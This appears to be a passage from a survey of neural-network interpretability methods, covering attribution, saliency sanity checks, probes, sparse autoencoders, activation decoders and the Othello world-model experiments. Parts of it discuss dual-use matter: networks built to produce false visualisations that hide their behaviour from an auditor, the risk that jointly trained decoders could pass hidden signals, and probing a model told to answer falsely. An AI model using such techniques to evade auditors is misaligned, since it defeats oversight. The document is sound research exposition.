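Learned priors, such as a generator trained on photographs, produce the most realistic pictures, but they may make it unclear which parts come from the classifier. If the training photographs showed dumbbells only in people's hands, the generator could add an arm even if the classifier ignored arms. Google's images used a preference for correlated neighbouring pixels, which could hardly produce an arm by itself, so the arm in those images almost certainly came from the classifier.

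One could avoid the prior by picking out the real photographs with the highest scores. These would also show arms, whether or not the arms affected the score. The main reason *Feature Visualization* gives for building images instead is that doing so can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it.

A single image can still mislead, because it shows only one way of getting a high score. *Feature Visualization* describes a hidden unit that seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images for the unit and optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur. A real photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated it. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Mixed responses like this are one reason researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to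 look for combinations of units instead.

Newer methods try to keep the images natural without a generator. MACO, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), breaks an image down into waves, fixes their strengths and optimises only their positions. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the image's feature statistics to those of real images. Both methods produce clearer images for large modern networks, but they still rely on statistics of natural images that come from outside the classifier.

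### Dividing the credit among the parts of an input

Attribution methods start from a given input and score each part of it. The simplest uses the gradient again. Near any particular image, a weighted sum of the pixels approximates the logit, and each weight shows how much its pixel matters to that sum. These weights are the gradient of the logit at that image. Simonyan and colleagues display the size of the gradient at each pixel as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the logit most.

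The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an input's importance when a network is already sure of its answer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

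Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path to the input x from a baseline x′, such as a black image. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the path from 0 to 2 has gradient 1 in its first half and 0 in its second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1, which is exactly f(2) − f(0). The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradients along the path are enough.

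The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. Any pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If a classifier depended entirely on a black tag in the corner of a photograph, integrated gradients with a black baseline would still give the tag zero attribution.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cost sharing, divide the credit differently. The features are switched from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and each feature's credit is the resulting change in the output, averaged over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path. Shapley values give each feature one half because whichever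 feature changes second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. There are n! orders for n features, so programs such as SHAP have to approximate the average for images.

Shapley values can also be the same for two networks that have learned different rules from HappyFaces. Suppose that x₁ is 1 when there is a smile and x₂ is 1 when there is the word HAPPY, and that each is 0 otherwise. A network that requires both cues computes min(x₁, x₂), and one that requires only one of them computes max(x₁, x₂). For a training picture with both cues, each cue has a Shapley value of one half in both networks. For a smiling face marked SAD, the first network would output 0 and the second would output 1.

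Explanation methods often disagree about real networks too. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their hidden layers differ. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain the output, but it means integrated gradients gives identical attributions for the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, which compute the same function with very different hidden layers. A method that meets this requirement can at best show which function a network has learned, not how the network represents the world.

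LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only black-box access. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide an image into patches of similar pixels and make many copies of it, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. They record the classifier's probability for each copy and fit a weighted sum to the results, with one coefficient per patch and a limit on how many can be non-zero. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. A copy at distance D has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how local the explanation is. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation. For text, words replace patches.

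LIME explains an image's label in terms of patches of the image, so it cannot identify features that patches cannot represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole photograph, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

### The smallest change that flips the label

A counterfactual explanation is an altered copy of the input that gets a different label. Given an input x and a target label t, the aim is to find the closest x̃ to x with G(x̃) = t, where G is the classifier's output. If replacing the snow in a photograph changes the label from "wolf" to "husky", the label depended on the snow. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual is easy to check, since anyone can submit the altered photograph to the classifier.

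If closeness is measured by the total change in pixel values, the closest image with another label is usually an adversarial example, with changes too faint for a person to see or interpret. Researchers therefore use image generators to keep the changes visible and realistic. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution to choose the region to change, then redraws it with a generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) instead lets users switch named concepts on and off. As with class visualisation, part of the result may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

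A good counterfactual also has to meet requirements that can conflict. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), each one should ideally change a single concept, but a set of them should reveal every feature the classifier uses.

Current methods often fail to show what a classifier has learned. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares several on photographs of faces, using a classifier that must recognise blond hair. DiME and ACE flip most labels through low-contrast changes. SCE flips labels reliably, but often by adding masks and textures that no longer look like a face. The paper also describes a poisoned classifier that relies on two cues. Changing only one cue leaves the other indicating the original class, so the label has roughly an even chance of flipping.

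### Snow, message headers and a tag on horse photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

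| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the task was fairly easy. Twelve students had already thought of snow, and the two mistakes made it easy to suspect. There was also no control group that looked at the photographs for longer without explanations. The study therefore provides little evidence about shortcuts that people don't suspect, which later user studies examined.

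A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because nobody had introduced the flaw on purpose. A classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

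The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on those pages but scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the worse version. After seeing explanations of a few posts, people recruited online with no expertise in machine learning were good at choosing the better one.

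The best-known discovery of this kind concerns horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older type that summarises small patches of an image statistically before classifying it. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

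The researchers explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method passes the output score back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until every pixel has a share. For the deep network, most of the score went to the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, it went to the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and according to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

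They then edited the photographs to test the explanation. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

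The deep network also used a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through its maps by eye but found with a program that groups similar maps. The network identified some aeroplane photographs partly by the padding added to make them square. This padding was mostly plain blue because the edges of the photographs showed sky. Changing it strongly affected the output. In both cases, the map suggested a rule that nobody had listed, and editing an input confirmed it.

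### Maps that hardly change when the weights do

Despite these successes, a plausible map may not reflect what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

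Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers the researchers had randomised. Its maps closely resembled those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any learning. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomised, but the positive and negative signs were scrambled. The outline persists partly because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, which contains the bird.

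Defenders of the failing methods replied that the test was flawed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a map of random noise would get an excellent score because it never resembles the previous map. They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch cannot affect the output whatever happens in the later layers, so the map should give it no credit before or after randomization.

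*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. Binder and colleagues also blurred the patches that each method had marked as important and measured how the output changed. This test reversed the ranking of several methods.

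| Method | Map after randomising weights | Redesigned or signed version of the test | Blurring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changes | passes | weaker |
| Integrated gradients | looks similar, signs scrambled | passes if signs count | weaker |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | passes | stronger |
| LRP | changes little | | stronger |

The blurring test also has a weakness: a blurred image is unlike the training images, so the output may change for that reason alone. Researchers still use the randomisation check, but with less confidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its specially built network change greatly when the check is applied. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the check's critics and applies it to new methods only as a complementary diagnostic. The table of results in Sarpong and Commey's survey is still based mostly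 on the 2018 tests and has no entries for SHAP or LIME.

### Visualisations that can show anything

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a similar challenge to class visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*, building networks that produce false visualisations. They took one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. A few extra units passed on the feather signal for photographs and the doughnut signal for synthetic images. The combined unit therefore responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut.

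The researchers could do this for every class at once, or make the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Changing all the visualisations in the last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 show nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. A dishonest developer could keep an auditor who relied on these pictures from seeing what a network responds to.

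Most networks don't contain such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary one. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same hidden units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

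They also proved a limit on what we can learn from the pictures. Suppose we know which images make a unit respond most and least, and how strongly it responds to each. For neural networks in general, no method can use this information to guarantee better predictions of the unit's response to new images than always guessing the midpoint between the two known responses. No method can even guarantee the right answer about which of the two a new response is closer to.

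This standard is demanding because it covers every network that could have produced the same two images. People could suspect that something was wrong with the dumbbells without predicting the response to every photograph. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network in this way, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

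*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Complete has the meaning given above, except that the baseline may be an average over many inputs. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

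The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by at most δ from its current value, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower a loan applicant's score.

1. The feature can vary continuously over a range around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to values in that range that are more than δ away.
2. The possible models include all those that show either behaviour within δ and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

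Under these assumptions, no rule for choosing between the two behaviours from the attributions alone can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. More exactly, a rule's lowest chance of being right among models with the first behaviour and its lowest chance among models with the second add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

Two models that use only income show why. Let the baseline be 0, the applicant's income be 1 and δ be 0.2. The first model's score equals income. The second model's score rises from 0 to 1.2 at an income of 0.8, then falls to 1 at an income of 1 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0, which is 1 for both models. Yet a small raise would increase the applicant's score under the first model and decrease it under the second.

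So a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the model doesn't use the feature. The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be simple, such as linear ones, or to plain gradients, which are not complete and which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for small enough changes. Integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a user can conclude from them. Sarpong and Commey describe a different result when they summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

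A defender can object that the guarantee has to hold for every possible model, including ones that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people usually look at whole regions of an attribution map.

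*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a different problem, which occurs when features are strongly correlated. Retraining a model with a different random seed can change the feature that SHAP ranks first, for example from an applicant's income to their debt-to-income ratio. The top feature changed in 68% of 77 public data sets. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which feature matters in the world, but not necessarily a fault when the question is what one network has learned, because two networks trained on HappyFaces may really differ in whether they rely on the face or the word.

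Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model on many altered inputs, as in designed tests. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, detecting an effect of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so someone first has to suspect the watermark, perhaps after seeing it highlighted in a saliency map.

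## The view that the hidden layers must be read

Designed inputs and attribution methods both study a network through its outputs. Other researchers record and study the numbers in its hidden layers. They point out that a label discards nearly everything the network has computed. A label chosen from ten digits carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while the layer that produced it may hold hundreds of numbers.

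Hidden layers can help predict what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried. This is a reply to defenders of black-box testing, who would call differences between hidden layers harmless if they never change a label. If the pneumonia classifier's hidden layers sharply separate scans by hospital, that is a reason to test it on scans from a new hospital before anyone there relies on it. Developers also often reuse an encoder by replacing the head with one trained for another task, and information that had no effect on the old labels may then affect the new ones.

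### Probes and concept activation vectors

The standard tool is the probe. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a typical use. A network judges whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers want to know whether it represents the tense of the main verb. They proceed in four steps.

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that nothing they do later can alter its representations.
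2. Run sentences of known tense through the network and record the hidden layer, h, for each one.
3. Train a second, much smaller classifier to predict the tense from h. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), and this training adjusts only W and b.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the commonest tense.

With only two possible answers, a linear probe has a single weight vector, w, and a bias, b. It predicts "past" when w · h + b is above zero, where h is the representation. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden numbers, and w · h measures how far h lies along it.

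The choice of examples matters as much as it does in a designed test. If the same verbs appeared in steps 3 and 4, the probe could succeed by memorising which verbs are in the past tense, so Ravichander and colleagues used different verbs in the two steps. Similarly, a "smile" probe trained on the labelled HappyFaces pictures might detect the word HAPPY instead, because smiles and the word always occur together in those pictures.

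In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues used directions of this kind to explain a classifier's outputs. To test whether a classifier's "zebra" class depends on stripes, we collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate their hidden-layer representations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. We then compute ∇S_c(h) · v, where S_c is the zebra logit as a function of the hidden-layer representation h. This is the rate at which the logit would rise if the representation moved slightly in the "striped" direction. The score for the class is the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

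Unlike the patches in a LIME explanation, a direction can stand for a property of the whole image, such as a sepia tint. However, like a saliency map, the score describes only how small changes affect the output, and someone still has to think of a concept, such as stripes, and collect examples of it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for directions without being given any property to find. An autoencoder is a network whose training makes its output match its input. A sparse autoencoder for a hidden layer rewrites each representation as

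h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k

where the dᵢ are directions it has learned, called features, and each fᵢ is zero or a positive number that gives the feature's strength for this input. In the basic version, training minimises ‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second makes strengths costly, so that only a few features are active for any one input. There are usually several times more features than hidden numbers. For the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, for example, one published autoencoder has 16,384 features for a layer of 3,584 numbers.

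Researchers hope that each feature will have a clearer meaning than a single hidden unit. A person or a language model names each feature after looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. Because the features are found before they are named, they can reveal something that nobody suspected. A method called SHIFT uses this to remove shortcuts from classifiers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists several common faults in these features. Some never become active, some duplicate others, and a single concept may split across several features. Training with a different random seed can also produce different features for the same network, which makes it harder to treat them as the network's own concepts. Finding the features requires no labels, but when the property is known, they don't consistently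 beat ordinary probes, according to work cited in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026).

### Decoders that describe a hidden layer in words

Sparse autoencoders produce complex outputs that researchers still have to interpret, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. Researchers have therefore trained language models to put the contents of a hidden layer into words.

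One type, the activation oracle, is a lightly retrained copy of the language model under study that answers questions. The researcher runs some text through the original model and records the hidden layer at each token. The researcher then inserts the recorded numbers into a row of placeholders in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training mixes conversations about hidden layers, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. This training takes 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers then used the oracles on altered versions of the original models without further training, as an auditor would.

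An oracle's answers are hard to evaluate. A hidden layer often contains enough information to reconstruct the surrounding text, so the oracle may do that and answer from the text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this the text-inversion confound. When this happens, a correct answer gives no evidence of how the model interpreted the text.

Many answers are too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of published oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers had this problem. Asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that agree often enough is a partial remedy the paper describes, but it won't help if the oracle makes the same mistake every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts,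 so an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the hidden layer lacks it.

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One copy turns a hidden-layer vector h into a short text z, and the other turns z back into a vector, AR(z). After a first stage on explanations written by another language model, training minimises the average of

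1 − cos(AR(z), h)

where the cosine is 1 if the reconstructed vector points in the same direction as the original. If the text leaves out something important about h, the second copy should be unable to recover it.

However, a text can be good enough to reconstruct h and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text has enough information to recreate h. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares the reconstruction with one vector at a time, so the text doesn't have to rule out other accounts of h. Since the two copies learn together, a phrase could also serve as a signal between them without having its ordinary meaning.

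These decoders also confabulate in practice, adding details that the vectors don't support. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that confabulation grows as the decoders train. They propose scoring each text by how well it predicts the whole range of vectors compatible with it, instead of a single vector. This slowed the growth of confabulation across three families of models but did not stop it. A decoder's sentence is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test with a probe or an intervention.

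### The Othello experiment

The best-known evidence that a network can form a model of a world it has never seen comes from the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then turn to the player's colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in Othello from a list of the previous moves. The model was in effect a classifier with 60 labels, one for each square except the middle four, which are filled at the start. It received no board, rules or colours. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games,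 the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer did much better, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the random network. So the trained network seemed to represent the board, but not linearly.

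Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the linear form by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". The network has to predict moves for both players in turn, so the relevant distinction is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The new labels raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from 75% to 99.6%.

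The choice matters because a linear probe for a disc's colour can fail even if the network perfectly represents whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. Guessing the colour of the rest would give it an accuracy of around 76%, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

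The board can be described as the player to move sees it or as a spectator would. Both descriptions specify the same board, but only the first is a simple function of the hidden layer. Under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the network therefore has a world model if M is the first description, but not if M is the second. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can miss a representation by projecting their own categories onto a network. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

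The finding is also less impressive for whether a square is occupied than for who owns the disc on it. Occupancy depends only on whether the square's token has appeared in the list of moves, so a linear function could read it from the input, and it doesn't count as learned. To determine a disc's owner, the network has to work out every capture since the disc was placed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently confirmed the linear form and found it even in a network with one layer.

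Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the board to choose its moves, so both teams intervened. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked a square and changed the hidden numbers, x, until their probe's output showed a different disc there. Each step was x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board and α is the step size. They repeated this at a chosen layer and every layer after it, because later layers also receive information that the first change did not affect. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

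Without the intervention, the network averaged 2.68 errors per board because it was still predicting moves for the original board. The intervention reduced the average to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned those positions from its training games, yet it predicted the moves that the rules would allow.

Nanda and colleagues got the same result by adding a single vector at each layer. Pushing the hidden numbers in the "mine" direction for an opponent's square cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and pushing in the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

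Li, Hopkins and colleagues also used the interventions to measure which squares mattered for a given move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. A second network, trained on championship games, also depended on many other squares, as expected if it had learned something about good play. Attribution over the input could not have scored squares, because the network received only a list of earlier moves and never the board itself.

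The board encoded in the hidden layers doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, correct move predictions increasingly appeared in earlier layers than the complete board did. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Changing the encoded board still changed the predictions in these positions, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably combines several methods. Other researchers have since explained much of what such game models do as collections of rules of thumb.

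Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, looked for similar representations in two networks that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Zhang reports the results as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, linear probes reached 0.85 in one simulator and 0.81 in the other, while probes on the raw pixels and on a network with random weights did worse than guessing the average. But for the paddle, a linear probe on the raw pixels scored 0.999, so finding the paddle in a hidden layer is almost no evidence of what training added.

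### Information that a network holds but does not use

High probe accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the representation contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by comparing probes' accuracy on a real task with their accuracy on a meaningless control task. In the real task, a probe predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from a hidden layer of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word had a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

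| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to recognise.

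*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the method because the control task is unlike language. The task always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, although it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also challenges the method. It found that accuracy on random tags dropped sharply when the network had random weights, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

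Researchers still use the idea, but they now tend to design the control to test a specific suspicion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined whether probes meant to predict a model's success might only detect a hidden state's position in the text. One control shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls.

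A probe can pass this kind of test and still detect information that doesn't help the network with its task. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They compared these with networks trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. In one comparison, a tense probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on the other, where guessing would give 50%.

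Much of this information came from the word vectors with which the networks had started, which earlier training on other text had produced. With random word vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. They were still above chance, and still almost equal. In a simpler test, the networks only had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers put the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. Probes could tell which strings contained a *c*, although it was pure noise for the task. Networks with fewer hidden numbers kept less of this noise. (One can also add unused information to a network deliberately.)

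We can test whether a network uses a property by removing that property from a hidden layer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text around them. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the hidden layer to zero out the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer, then passed the altered representation to BERT's head. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test its input included the word it had to predict.

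| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
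| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find where phrases start and end more than 83% of the time, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Removing the part of speech made it much worse than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the property mattered for predicting words.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses information about grammatical relations, but their table provides little support for that. They removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden layer, which left almost nothing, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

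The phrase-boundary result doesn't prove that BERT ignores phrases either. The researchers removed the information just before the head, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%.

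### Features that a probe shares with the network

A probe's direction can combine information that the network uses with information that it does not. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the two. They showed Gemma 2 a set of statements, such as simple claims about cities, and instructed it to answer falsely when asked whether each one was true. A probe on one hidden layer distinguished the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly.

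The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer down into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, using |w · dᵢ|, and again by how sensitive the answer was to each one, using the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False). The top 16 features in the two rankings had only two in common, and the top 200 had 22. By chance, the top 200 would be expected to share between two and three.

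They then removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions, fᵢdᵢ, from the hidden layer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the network's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's own score more than the shared features did. Much of what the probe measured therefore had little influence on the network's answers.

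The difference between 27% and 6% overstates how well the method generalises. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one main task.

It also does not show that the probe found the wrong direction, because removing that entire direction changed 18.1% of answers. The most effective group of 16 features, which changed 17.6%, also came from the probe, but the researchers chose it based on how strongly each feature was active as well as its alignment. A probe's weights show what the probe would respond to, not what is usually present, so it would be a mistake to read a network's reasons directly from them.

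In a test with 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and the network didn't become more honest. The features may represent a leaning towards the answer "True" as much as the truth of the statement.

### What an intervention proves and how it can mislead

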